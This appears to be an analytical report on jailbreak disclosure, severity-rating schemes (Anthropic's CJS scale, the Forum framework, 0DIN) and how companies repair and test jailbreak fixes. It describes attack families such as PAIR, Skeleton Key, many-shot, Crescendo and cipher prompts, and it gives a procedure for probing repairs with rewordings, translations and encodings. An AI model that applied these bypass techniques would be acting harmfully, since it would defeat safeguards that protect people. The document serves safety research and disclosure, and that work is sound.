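A person who gets Fable 5 to find a common type of flaw may have only what Anthropic calls a minor jailbreak. The finder and the company could sincerely disagree about how serious it is, because the model did something it had just refused to do, but the request fell within the company's safety margin.

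Other subjects fall outside the cyber classifiers, including most fraud, cheating in games and the theft of cryptocurrency wallets, though separate classifiers block some of these. Anthropic also does not try to stop people from extracting Claude's system prompt, the instructions it gives the model before a conversation begins. It already publishes those instructions, so it has nothing to fix when a viral post "leaks" them.

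### Reports that fall outside the rules

Google says it leaves jailbreaks out of its vulnerability programme, and prefers reports made inside the product, because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Gleave and Barton-Cooper dispute that reason, since some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples. They also tried Google's reporting tools. A user can mark an answer with a thumbs-down and label it offensive or unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement and can't track the report. According to the legal complaint form, submitting it doesn't guarantee any action. Both tools are built for complaints about a particular answer and have no place to explain the jailbreak that produced it.

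Thumbs-down ratings are a poor way to report a jailbreak to a company that wants to patch it. Google might learn from a thousand of them that something is wrong, but its staff would still have to work out which conversations used the same trick.

xAI directs reports of model issues to an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, attaching screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. This is one case, and xAI could have fixed the jailbreak without writing back. But someone in his position would have to keep testing the model to find out.

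Scope rules can also put the person who finds a jailbreak at legal risk. Trying to get harmful answers usually breaks a company's terms of use, and the promises that protect security researchers from legal action may not cover work the programme excludes.

Companies may also stay silent for legal reasons. Gleave cites scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's risks could later help someone sue the developer for negligence. A company worried about this would have a reason not to acknowledge a report. There is no direct evidence that this happened at xAI, and an understaffed safety team could also explain the silence.

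In its Summer 2026 Safety Index, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute considered how companies handle disclosure and bug bounties. It gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−. These grades are too broad to settle much about reporting routes, since Google DeepMind received the same grade as the two companies that accept jailbreak reports.

### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

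Once a report reaches the right team, it is triaged by urgency. Until recently, companies did this by private rules. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that Anthropic explicitly modelled the scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which software companies use to rate the severity of flaws.

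The scale runs from CJS-0 ("informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 ("critical"). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. The rating has four steps:

1. The rater scores capability gain, meaning how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available. The top score is 4. If the score is 0, the rating ends there at CJS-0.
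2. If there is some gain, the rater scores breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability.
3. The rater adds the four scores, and the total determines an initial level.
4. The rater may raise that level but may not lower it.

To score a 4 for capability gain, a jailbreak must produce expert-level work or greatly speed up experts, with severe consequences if misused. Unreliable output lowers the score. If a jailbroken model lists 50 supposed flaws in a program and only two are real, an attacker would need expertise to identify them, which the model was supposed to provide.

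Breadth measures how many targets, tasks or kinds of attack the same jailbreak works on. A method that helps with only one software flaw scores 0. Ease of weaponization measures how little work remains for an attacker who already has the method. The score is higher if the model does most of that work and the attacker needs little skill at prompting.

Discoverability measures how easily an attacker could get the method. A jailbreak gets the full score if it is already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be. It gets 0 if finding it takes months of specialist work "and/or" a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential. The draft is unclear about how to score a jailbreak that is easy to find but that one researcher has reported privately, because it qualifies for both the full score and 0. This matters to a company deciding how fast to act, since someone else may soon find the same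 jailbreak.

The published examples cover both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many hacking tasks rates CJS-4, according to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026). The CJS-0 example, based on common tutorials, involves SQL injection, an old trick in which an attacker types database commands into a website's form.

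Another set of examples uses Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have rated as severe. The same jailbreak today rates CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

Anthropic gives three reasons for raising a jailbreak's level in the last step: it has already produced something severe, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in common software; a fix is unlikely soon; or it becomes much worse when combined with another open finding. Publicity isn't on the list, but the list isn't exhaustive, so a rater could still take it into account.

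### The Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework

The Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026 and is taking comments until 21 December. Tom's Hardware calls it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft but could not confirm that the company was involved.

The Forum's framework also has four components, each with a score from 0 to 3. Two measure severity:

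- **Capability gain** is 0 if the jailbreak offers nothing beyond existing models and tools. It is 3 if the jailbroken model is about as capable at cyberattacks as it would be without safeguards.
- **Capability scope** is 0 if the jailbreak works for one action or target and nobody can adapt it to others. It is 3 if the same method works across at least two unrelated kinds of attack.

The other two measure likelihood:

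- **Ease of deployment** is 0 if a knowledgeable person has to guide the model throughout. It is 3 if a novice can set off an automated attack with little effort.
- **Ease of discovery** is 0 if finding the jailbreak takes a great deal of money, special access or specialised infrastructure. It is 3 if anyone can look it up.

The scores add up to a final rating from low to critical. Tom's Hardware reports that capability gain acts as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores, so a jailbreak with no gain can't earn a high rating by being easy to find and use. It gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to crash a website by flooding it with traffic. Criminals already sell that service, so the jailbreak gives an attacker no new capability unless it does the job better.

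The Forum says that companies should deal with a jailbreak rated 0 through their ordinary policies and standard cybersecurity ratings, and that it may still be harmful.

The two schemes may score confidentially reported jailbreaks differently. On Anthropic's scale, discoverability can drop to 0 if a trusted reporter keeps the jailbreak private. On the Forum's scale, as Tom's Hardware describes it, a 0 depends on how hard the jailbreak is to find, so an easy one would score above 0 even if the first finder told nobody else. The Forum's rule seems the better guide to the danger, since one person's silence doesn't stop others from looking.

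### Scoring a viral jailbreak and a private one

Suppose a role-play prompt on X gets two million views. Anyone can paste it in, and it makes a model explain several kinds of beginner-level website attacks that free tutorials cover. The same week, a specialist team privately reports a jailbreak that took months to find. This jailbreak takes some skill to use, but it gets the model to discover and exploit serious flaws that no other tool can find.

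The scores below are a plausible reading of Anthropic's four axes, assuming each runs from 0 to 4, as capability gain does. The last column shows what would happen if someone leaked the private jailbreak.

| Axis | Viral jailbreak | Private jailbreak | Private jailbreak after a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Breadth | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of weaponization | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Discoverability | 4 | 0 | 4 |
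| Simple total | 11 | 9 | 13 |
| Result | CJS-0 | Level for 9 points | Level for 13 points |

The private jailbreak ranks higher, even though the viral one would lead on a simple total, 11 to 9. The viral jailbreak's capability gain is 0, so its rating stops before the rater reaches the other axes. The leak then adds four points to the private jailbreak, which could move it up a level.

The Forum's components rank the two jailbreaks in the same order. The viral jailbreak might score 0 for capability gain, 2 for scope, 3 for deployment and 3 for discovery, totalling 8. The private one might score 3, 2, 1 and 0, totalling 6. The totals alone would again rank the viral jailbreak higher, but the ceiling set by capability gain reverses that result. A leak would raise the private jailbreak's total from 6 to 9.

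Both schemes therefore count public availability, but only for jailbreaks that give an attacker something new. Neither counts audience size. Under Anthropic's rule, a method posted on an obscure public forum gets the same full discoverability score as one with two million views. A viral screenshot doesn't raise the score unless it helps someone work out the method.

A third published scheme would probably rank the two the other way round. 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI models, uses a formula that 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* sets out with a worked example:

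Score = 10 × (0.25 × *V* + 0.15 × *M* + 0.3 × *R* + 0.3 × *F*)

Here *V* is the share of tested companies whose models the jailbreak affects, *M* is the share of tested models it affects, *R* is the share of subjects it can be adapted to, and *F* is the average fidelity of the answers. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes fidelity as how much prohibited content the model produces. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak scores 6.95 if it affects three of five companies and seven of ten models, can be adapted to two of three subjects, and has 80% fidelity.

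The viral prompt would score 8.9 if it worked on models from four of five companies and eight of ten models overall, adapted to all three subjects, and had 90% fidelity. The private jailbreak would score at most 6.65 if it worked on only one model from one company, however dangerous the answers were. The formula has no term for capability gain or for whether the method is public.

That makes some sense for a programme that deals with many companies, since a jailbreak that works on most of their models creates repair work for all of them. But it also means a company could defend almost any order of repairs by choosing a scheme that supports it. According to Thal, 0DIN uses its scores to standardise how it triages and discloses jailbreaks.

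### Objections to the schemes

Companies rate the flaws in their own models. Gleave points out that developers like to advertise how well their models resist outside testers, which gives them a reason to play down a successful attack. Anthropic's rule against lowering a calculated level makes this somewhat harder. But the calculation starts with the company's own judgement of capability gain, and it ends there if that score is 0.

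That judgement is hard even for someone without a stake in the answer. The rater has to know what every other available tool can do, and experts can reasonably disagree about whether a model saved an attacker two days or two months. Shah was right that a count of universal jailbreaks doesn't measure their severity. But outsiders can check a claim about how severe a particular jailbreak is only if the company publishes its rating and reasons. Gleave proposes letting people who find jailbreaks appeal to an independent expert. Senior managers would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and the company would include these decisions in its published statistics.

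Another problem is that the baseline moves. As other tools improve, a jailbreak's rating can drop to 0 without anyone fixing it, so part of a slow company's backlog may become "informational". A rating can also fall because another company is careless. In the traffic-flooding example, Tom's Hardware counts models with fewer safeguards among the attacker's alternatives. If one company protects its model poorly, jailbreaks of a better-protected rival give an attacker less of an advantage and therefore rate lower. This accurately measures added danger, but it lets the whole industry benefit from its weakest member's poor safeguards.

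Anthropic's test for capability gain also gives more weight to experts, because the rater considers whether the jailbreak helps people who already know the field, "and not only novices". A prompt that let thousands of beginners do what a few hundred professionals can already do might therefore score low, although it could cause a lot of damage. Mitchell reports a broader version of the test that also counts a large cut in the expertise, time or resources needed for an attack. How raters treat beginners may depend on which wording remains after the revisions.

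Both schemes cover only cyber misuse, so neither gives a rating to a jailbreak that produces nerve agent instructions, racist abuse or encouragement to self-harm. 0DIN's scheme fills part of this gap by covering illicit drugs, chemical and biological threats, genetic manipulation and copyright. None of the three includes embarrassment as a factor, so a company that rushes to fix a chatbot that insults its customers is acting for some other reason, perhaps a good commercial one.

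Kumari reports that Microsoft recommends judging an incident by its consequences, such as whether someone gained unauthorised access, rather than by the technique alone. This works well after an attack and covers every kind of harm, but it helps less with a newly reported jailbreak that nobody has misused yet.

Severity ratings also don't fully determine the order in which companies fix jailbreaks. Anthropic may raise a jailbreak's level because no fix is in sight, but the higher level doesn't make it quicker to repair. A company might sensibly spend an hour blocking a trivial prompt before starting a month's work on a critical one. Anthropic presents its scale mainly as a way for developers and governments to discuss risks in consistent terms. According to Kumari, the Forum's stated aims also include helping organisations decide what to fix first.

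Neither scheme can yet explain much about how companies behave. Anthropic calls its scale an early draft, and the Forum advises against relying on version 1.0 while it collects comments. The schemes are better evidence of which jailbreaks the industry thinks should be fixed first than of which ones it has fixed first.

### Deadlines in law

Even when a company rates a jailbreak as critical, it generally decides for itself when to fix it. Gleave mentions mandatory deadlines for fixes only as something a future independent clearing house for reports might make possible. The main AI laws appear to set deadlines for reporting incidents to the authorities, but not for fixing jailbreaks.

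The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures without undue delay. The accompanying code of practice sets deadlines for the first report, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to people's health. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote a sample safety framework for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the code's safety chapter. One version of the sample also sets reporting deadlines according to the severity of the incident.

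California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. The deadlines apply only to incidents that meet the law's definition, and a jailbreak that nobody has used to cause harm may not qualify. A company could receive a private report of a severe jailbreak and spend three months repairing it without missing a deadline under these laws.

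## Repairing a jailbreak and checking that the repair holds

A company can try to stop a jailbreak in several ways. An engineer could probably add a text filter in minutes, while retraining the model can take months. The quickest repairs mostly stop the exact prompt posted, while slower ones are more likely to stop the method behind it.

### Blocking the posted text

The simplest repair is a filter that rejects any message containing the words of the jailbreak. Suppose the library in the earlier example fixes its crossword leak by blocking every message that contains the word "crossword". The posted prompt stops working at once, but a reader can ask for a word search instead, and the filter also blocks readers who only want a crossword about rivers.

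A filter can also look for a pattern, such as two phrases within a few words of each other. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) had a language model write such patterns after seeing a few examples of a jailbreak. The model revised them until they caught the examples while blocking as few harmless prompts as possible. With one example of each type of jailbreak, the patterns cut the success rate of the same attacks by a factor of more than 15, but they did much worse against altered versions. Adding typos to old jailbreaks made them work again on GPT-3.5, which suggests the same weakness.

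No company appears to have published how long this kind of repair takes. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) mentions pattern filters only as a layer the company might add if its models became too easy to jailbreak.

### Changing the system prompt

A company can also add a warning about the trick to the model's system prompt. This requires no training, so it could take effect within hours. None of the six large developers appears to have published an example of fixing a jailbreak this way.

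The nearest evidence comes from another defence that Peng and colleagues tested, which added a short text to the end of each user's message. A language model wrote the text and revised it until the attack failed and similar harmless requests still worked. When the defences had only the original examples to learn from, this one beat the pattern filters and a retrained classifier. With extra examples, it barely improved and both of the others overtook it.

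An added warning is another instruction that can conflict with the user's, and many jailbreaks work by getting the model to follow the wrong one. A broadly worded warning can also cause false positives. If the library tells its chatbot to be suspicious of puzzles, the chatbot may again refuse the reader who wants a crossword about rivers.

### Closing accounts

Closing the account of someone who used a jailbreak stops that person, at least until they open another account, but the jailbreak still works for everyone else.

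Bans are more useful against people who are still developing a jailbreak, because their failed attempts set off the company's classifiers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes several months of tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. OpenAI switched off account bans for the testers. By the end, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and their attempts triggered many warnings. OpenAI concludes that its monitoring would probably catch an ordinary attacker doing the same thing and eventually lead to a ban.

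Someone who copies a finished jailbreak from a public post skips the failed attempts involved in developing one, and so may trigger few warnings. Bans are therefore probably least useful against public jailbreaks. Bans also make false positives more harmful, since a wrongly banned user loses the whole service instead of one answer.

### Retraining a classifier with rapid response

A classifier can learn to recognise a trick from examples. If the library trains one on many crossword requests that try to get endings and many that don't, the classifier may learn the difference. But when a jailbreak is new, the company may have only one example, the prompt in the post.

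Peng and colleagues, a team that included Anthropic researchers, developed a way around this. They argue that companies can't rely on defences meant to resist every attack, because people have publicly broken some of the best ones within hours of release. They propose watching for new jailbreaks and quickly blocking the whole family that each belongs to, which they call rapid response. Their most effective version works like this:

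1. The company collects one or a few prompts that got past its safeguards.
2. A language model summarises the trick in each prompt, then writes new prompts that use the same trick to ask for other harmful things. The researchers made 1,000 attempts at this for each type of jailbreak. From the library's one crossword prompt, the model would write others that fish for the endings of different books.
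3. The company trains a guard, a classifier that reads each message before the main model does, on these variants and on real harmless requests.
4. It sets the guard's threshold so that the guard blocks about the same share of harmless requests as before.

To test this, the researchers built a benchmark from six types of jailbreak, each with an altered version that was not in the guard's training data.

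| Type of jailbreak | Basic method | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A second AI revises the prompt until it works | Adds translation, stray characters and misspellings |
| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in a code or table task | Hides it in a paragraph to complete |
| Skeleton Key | Asks for a warning in place of a refusal | Also asks the model to begin by agreeing |
| Many-shot | Fills the prompt with examples of harmful answers | Uses more examples |
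| Crescendo | Builds up from harmless questions | Encodes the user's messages |
| Cipher | Puts the request in code | Uses a different code |

The researchers used three separate sets of 100 harmful requests, one for training, one for testing the same attacks and one for testing altered versions of them, so a guard that had only memorised the training requests would have failed. They put the guard in front of GPT-4o and two small models that anyone can download.

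After retraining on one example of each type, the guard cut the average success rate of the same attacks by 99.6% (a factor of more than 240) and that of the altered versions by 93.6% (a factor of more than 15).

Most of the improvement came from the generated variants. The average attack success rate across both kinds of test was 12% without them and about 1.3% with all 1,000 attempts. The pattern filters also improved, but the attack success rate against them only roughly halved.

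The researchers measured false positives on real requests that people had sent to ChatGPT, after filtering out inappropriate ones. All five defences increased refusals of these requests, and the retrained guard increased them the least. The comparison may make the retrained guard look somewhat better than it is, because it had trained on harmless requests from the same collection and the original guard probably hadn't.

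The altered versions are a reasonable stand-in for attackers who adapt, but the researchers chose them in advance. Someone who keeps probing the new guard might find an attack that gets through more often, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the response works could design around it. Rapid response also begins only after someone has jailbroken the model. That may be acceptable if an attacker needs weeks of help from the model, but rapid response is little use if a single answer is enough to cause serious harm.

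### How quickly classifiers go out of date

A repaired classifier also has to handle new jailbreaks. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how fast a classifier deteriorates. They assembled about 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023, trained a classifier on the first month and left it unchanged.

At first the detector missed 0.2% of jailbreaks, but nine months later it missed 5.5%. The researchers then tried retraining it every week. Labelling every prompt by hand would be too expensive for a real company, so in the main version the detector labelled each week's prompts itself and trained on its own labels. This can work if the new jailbreaks are similar enough to the old ones for the detector to recognise most of them.

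The table gives the share of jailbreaks each detector missed when the researchers set it to block 0.1% of harmless requests.

| Detector | Missed over the whole period | Missed in the last month |
|---|---|---|
| Trained once, on the first month | 4.2% | 5.5% |
| Retrained monthly on its own labels | not given | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 0.3% | not given |

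The detector's own labels worked as well as human labels, but only when it started with enough labelled data. When it started with one week of data instead of a month, the self-labelling detector couldn't reach a false positive rate of 0.1%. At a rate of 0.3%, it missed 2.7% of jailbreaks with weekly retraining and 4.4% with monthly retraining. A detector that started with the same week of data but got human labels throughout missed 0.2%.

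These results probably make the job look easier than it is. About 3,000 of the jailbreak prompts come from 76 texts on the website JailbreakChat, each combined with many harmful questions. The researchers had no record of how often people used each text, so they simulated usage from the site's votes. Popular texts would keep reappearing for months after a detector had learned them. The researchers also left out jailbreaks spread over several messages and assumed that attackers weren't trying to evade the detector.

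The self-training detector did badly on unfamiliar attacks. The researchers tested it on two kinds of automatically generated jailbreak that weren't in the 2023 collection. Among the attempts that produced harmful answers, it caught only 14% of one kind and 10% of the other.

A second system, which looks at what a prompt does instead of how it reads, was more successful. When the model gives a harmful answer, this system separates the suspected jailbreak from the harmful request and tries the jailbreak with ten other requests, each for a different type of harm. If the model gives at least five types of harmful answer, the system reports a universal jailbreak. It caught 79% and 51% of the same unfamiliar attacks. But it works after the model has answered, so it's better suited to finding jailbreaks that need fixing than to blocking the first attempt.

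A detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% can still block more harmless requests than jailbreaks, because harmless requests are far more common. Suppose a service gets 10 million harmless requests and 1,000 jailbreak attempts a day. If the detector misses 0.3% of jailbreaks, it would block 997 of them along with 10,000 harmless requests, so only about one in eleven blocked requests would be a jailbreak.

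Anthropic says that the first prototype of its classifiers refused far too many harmless requests, but that a version from early 2025 raised refusals by only 0.38%. It reports that a later design, published in January 2026, refuses 0.05% of real traffic and needs a fortieth of the computation of a more basic version. In over 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found an attack that got all eight target questions answered in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

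### How fast companies say they respond

Anthropic tested rapid response on about 16,000 prompts from people who had tried to break its earlier classifiers. It sorted the prompts by date, generated variants of the first half and trained a new classifier on them. The attack success rate on the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%. The people who wrote those later prompts couldn't test them against the new classifier, so attackers who could would probably do better.

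Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, though Anthropic says deploying a classifier can take days. The share of questions blocked in one advanced biology set rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Those questions are much closer to forbidden subjects than most people's are, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use. Anthropic expected training on more harmless biology to bring the rate back down.

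The report is about jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For these, Anthropic says it can often adjust its classifiers within 1 to 10 days. It allows weeks to months for attacks that expose a more fundamental weakness and require a new kind of defence. The training and evaluation take under three hours, so most of the 1 to 10 days is presumably spent confirming the problem, deciding what to block and releasing the change.

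Anthropic names four factors that influence which repair it chooses and how soon it makes it:

- whether the jailbreak is widely known
- how much of the model's ability it preserves, and how many subjects it works on
- the resources that each possible repair would take
- the effect on legitimate users

The company doesn't explain how it weighs them, but it says directly that public availability affects its timetable, at least for weapons jailbreaks. This has a good safety reason, since more attackers can find a public jailbreak, so the statement doesn't show that embarrassment plays any part.

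The report also says that Anthropic pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for weapons jailbreaks. It doesn't name the forums, so it's unclear whether they include X, Reddit or Discord.

Anthropic predicted that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak for these weapons subjects would be available on at most 10% to 20% of days, or 36 to 73 days a year. If Anthropic repaired each one after five days and no two overlapped, a new one could appear every 25 to 50 days and the prediction would still hold. No outsider appears to have checked the prediction. Anthropic also gave itself 30 days to investigate and correct any change that could seriously weaken its case that the safeguards are sufficient.

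In June 2026, Anthropic promised to act faster on the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple power grids. It said it would start deploying preliminary repairs as soon as it confirmed the jailbreak's severity. It was also creating a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock.

OpenAI's clearest figure for repair time comes from ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. In July 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws in it. CAISI combined them with a way of hijacking the agent to build an attack that worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the agent's session. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day. That may not be typical for a jailbreak, because these were partly traditional software flaws.

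AISI's tests of OpenAI's biological safeguards are a closer comparison. The two teams met about once a week from May to August 2025, and AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. Different reports led OpenAI to change the product, correct how it enforced its policies or train its classifiers further. OpenAI doesn't say how long any of these repairs took.

OpenAI says in its system card for GPT-5.6 that it reproduces reported jailbreaks, mitigates them and tests again. It had also used more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, and it planned to continue automated testing after release. Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI don't appear to have published typical repair times.

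### Retraining, restricting or withdrawing the model

Retraining the model can fix weaknesses that a separate classifier misses, but it takes much longer. According to Piet and colleagues, retraining is so expensive and slow that the safety training in deployed models often lags the latest jailbreaks by months or more. The company also has to check everything else the model does, since new training can change unrelated answers. The repair protects only people who use the new version, as the 102-day delay with GPT-3.5 showed.

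A company can restrict a feature or block a whole subject while it works on a better repair. Anthropic did something similar as a precaution when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the block affected people who wanted help understanding symptoms or lab results. The false positives did less harm because the system sent these questions to a less capable Claude model rather than leaving them unanswered.

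Withdrawing a model stops every jailbreak of it, but also every legitimate use. A company can do this quickly but has strong reasons to avoid it. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for all users on 12 June 2026, after a US government order, and restored it with a new classifier on 1 July.

### What makes a repair faster or slower

A separate classifier makes repairs faster because the company can retrain and replace it without changing the model. Piet and colleagues give this as a reason for using one. Once the company has decided what the classifier should block, most of the remaining work is routine.

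That decision is slow for dual-use requests, which can serve harmless or harmful purposes. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the germ it protects against. Anthropic gives another example, the blood pressure drug captopril, which scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. A classifier that blocks everything about growing germs or isolating toxins would also block this work, while a looser one might help someone who claims to be doing medical research but is building a weapon.

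Anthropic spent several weeks narrowing Fable 5's biology classifier to reduce false positives. Its staff rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and produced new training data from the revised rules. They then retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. In Anthropic's own tests, the number of biology questions diverted to the weaker model fell by about 85%. A careful jailbreak repair on a dual-use subject would involve much the same steps. The training in 2025 took only 30 to 40 minutes, which suggests that deciding what to block takes most of the time.

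Testing for side effects also takes time, and a company under pressure may cut it short. It could release a broad block first and narrow it later, which would stop the jailbreak quickly but also block harmless requests for longer. Comparisons between companies should therefore include both the time to fix and how long the false positives last.

Copies of a model on other companies' services add another delay. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products on 1 July, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reported that Anthropic was still rolling out access on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. That delay concerned access to the whole model, so it doesn't show that new classifiers usually reach cloud services late. But Anthropic acknowledges in its safety policy that a partner's service may have different safeguards,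 and it keeps its account of how it handles them confidential. A test on Claude.ai may therefore not show whether the same jailbreak still works for a cloud customer.

A developer can publish a better guard for a model that people have already downloaded, but people who want harmful answers have no reason to install it.

### How to check a repair

A tester needs to know whether the company has blocked one text or the method, and what the repair has done to harmless requests. The following procedure covers both:

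1. **Prepare before the repair.** Save the posted prompt and write reworded versions, translations and harmless look-alikes. Run them all while the jailbreak still works. Drop any reworded version or translation that fails at this stage, because its failure after the repair would prove nothing.
2. **Retry the posted wording.** Use a new conversation each time, and make enough attempts to put a useful upper limit on the success rate. Note which model answers, since Fable 5 passes blocked requests to a weaker model and an answer from that model doesn't mean the jailbreak still works.
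3. **Try the reworded versions.** Include small changes, such as typos and synonyms, and larger ones that keep the trick but change the story around it. Report the two groups separately.
4. **Try other languages and encodings.** A classifier trained mainly on English examples may miss the same request in another language.
5. **Send the harmless look-alikes.** Some should put a harmless question inside the jailbreak. Others should be ordinary questions on nearby subjects. Communications of the ACM's *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks* gives the example of mustard, which Claude will discuss, and mustard gas, which it won't. For a cyber jailbreak, Anthropic's list of benign uses offers good material, including fixing a flaw that someone has already identified and asking about historical ones.
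6. **Repeat through every route.** Test the website, the access sold to developers and any cloud service that offers the model.
7. **Repeat after the next model release.** The new model may have different weaknesses, and the company may have changed the classifier in front of it.

Someone who hears about a jailbreak too late for the first step can sometimes run the tests on an older version of the model, but this won't help if the company has put the new classifier in front of that version too.

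The combination of results gives a clue to what the company did:

| Posted wording | Reworded versions and translations | Harmless look-alikes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Most still work | Allowed | The company blocked the text |
| Fails | English versions fail, some translations work | Allowed | The classifier had too few examples in other languages |
| Fails | Fail | Many newly blocked | The company blocked the whole subject or format |
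| Fails | Fail | Allowed | The repair probably covers the method |

If the safeguards block the harmless question inside the jailbreak but let the ordinary questions through, the company has probably set them to detect the trick itself. That may be a good repair, because few people have an innocent reason to use the trick.

It helps to send the same harmless look-alikes before and after the repair and count only those whose result changed. Suppose six changed, all from allowed to blocked. If the repair had no effect on harmless requests, each change would be equally likely to go either way. All six would go in the same direction only about 3% of the time (2 × 0.5⁶), so the repair has probably caused some false positives. With only three changes, the figure would be 25%, and the tester should send more requests before drawing a conclusion. The calculation treats the requests as independent,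 so they shouldn't all be versions of one question.

Even official testers can't always check whether a repair holds. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a universal jailbreak that AISI found in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied for the test, and The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop it. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem in the deployed version prevented AISI from testing how well the final safeguards worked.

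## Posting a jailbreak or reporting it privately

The usual practice in computer security is coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw reports it privately and publishes it only after an agreed or announced delay. It depends on the company being able to repair the flaw before the delay ends, and on the flaw affecting only that company's product. Jailbreaks often meet neither condition. In September 2025, AISI published a post, prepared with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, on how far computer security methods can help with flaws in AI safeguards.

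The finder has six main choices:

| Choice | Effect on the repair | Who can misuse the jailbreak meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Post it at once | The company can start as soon as its staff notice, probably under more pressure | Anyone, on every model it works on |
| Report it privately | Quick if the right team reads the report, but the company may ignore it | Only people who find it independently |
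| Report it with a publication deadline | The company has a date to work towards | Few people until the deadline, then anyone if the finder publishes a working method |
| Go through a coordinator such as CERT/CC | The coordinator can reach several companies and keeps dated records, but adds a step | Few people until the coordinator publishes |
| Sell it to a bounty | Someone with a reason to read the report receives it, if it is within scope | Few people, though the bounty's rules may decide when the finder can speak |
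| Keep it | The company has to discover the jailbreak by itself | Few people at first, more if others find it |

A finder can combine some of these, for example by writing to the company and to CERT/CC on the same day.

### Weighing speed against exposure

Posting gives more people the method but may shorten the time for which it works. A rough way to compare the two effects is to multiply the average number of people misusing the jailbreak each day, *A*, by the number of days it keeps working, *T*. Posting reduces the total only if

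*A*(posted) × *T*(posted) < *A*(private) × *T*(private)

In an invented example, two criminals discover a jailbreak on their own, and the company takes 60 days to act on a private report, which allows 120 person-days of misuse. If the finder posts the jailbreak instead, 200 people misuse it for the five days the company takes to fix it, or 1,000 person-days. Posting would match the private report only if the company fixed the jailbreak in about 14 hours. But if the company ignored the private report and the jailbreak worked for two years, the two criminals would have 1,460 person-days of misuse, and posting would have led to less misuse.

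So a good deal depends on whether the company will act on a private report, and whether it can. If no repair is possible for months, *T* is about the same either way and posting only adds attackers. But if the method has been on Reddit since last year, one more post adds few attackers.

This calculation leaves out how bad each misuse is. Neither total matters much for a prompt that makes a chatbot swear, but even one misuse might be too many if the prompt helps with a biological weapon. The calculation also leaves out any effect on later jailbreaks. For example, a company embarrassed by one post may build a better way to receive reports.

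### The case for posting at once

People who post jailbreaks often say they tried reporting them privately first. Infobae's *Prometía mayor seguridad* (2026), citing *Time*, reports that Pliny the Liberator, an anonymous and widely followed jailbreaker, began sharing techniques publicly after several companies ignored private warnings. Pliny now runs a Discord community of more than 20,000 members that develops jailbreaks. He has received money from the investor Marc Andreessen and worked with OpenAI on strengthening its safeguards. Posting evidently didn't hurt his reputation, and people who only report jailbreaks privately can't expect the same rewards.

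The experience of Fire and colleagues in 2025 supports the complaint. They reported their universal jailbreak to several leading companies through official channels, including bounty programmes and direct messages, and call the response "underwhelming". Some companies never answered, and others replied that such flaws were outside the scope of their bounties and suggested reporting them some other way.

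Landymore, in *It's Still Ludicrously Easy to Jailbreak the Strongest AI Models*, goes further and concludes that the companies don't care. That may be true of some, but the lack of replies doesn't prove it, since the companies may have fixed the jailbreaks without saying so.

The same case also counts against posting. Seven months after the original method was posted on Reddit, it still worked on many leading models. A post by someone with a large following might have led to more fixes, but most people who find jailbreaks don't have one.

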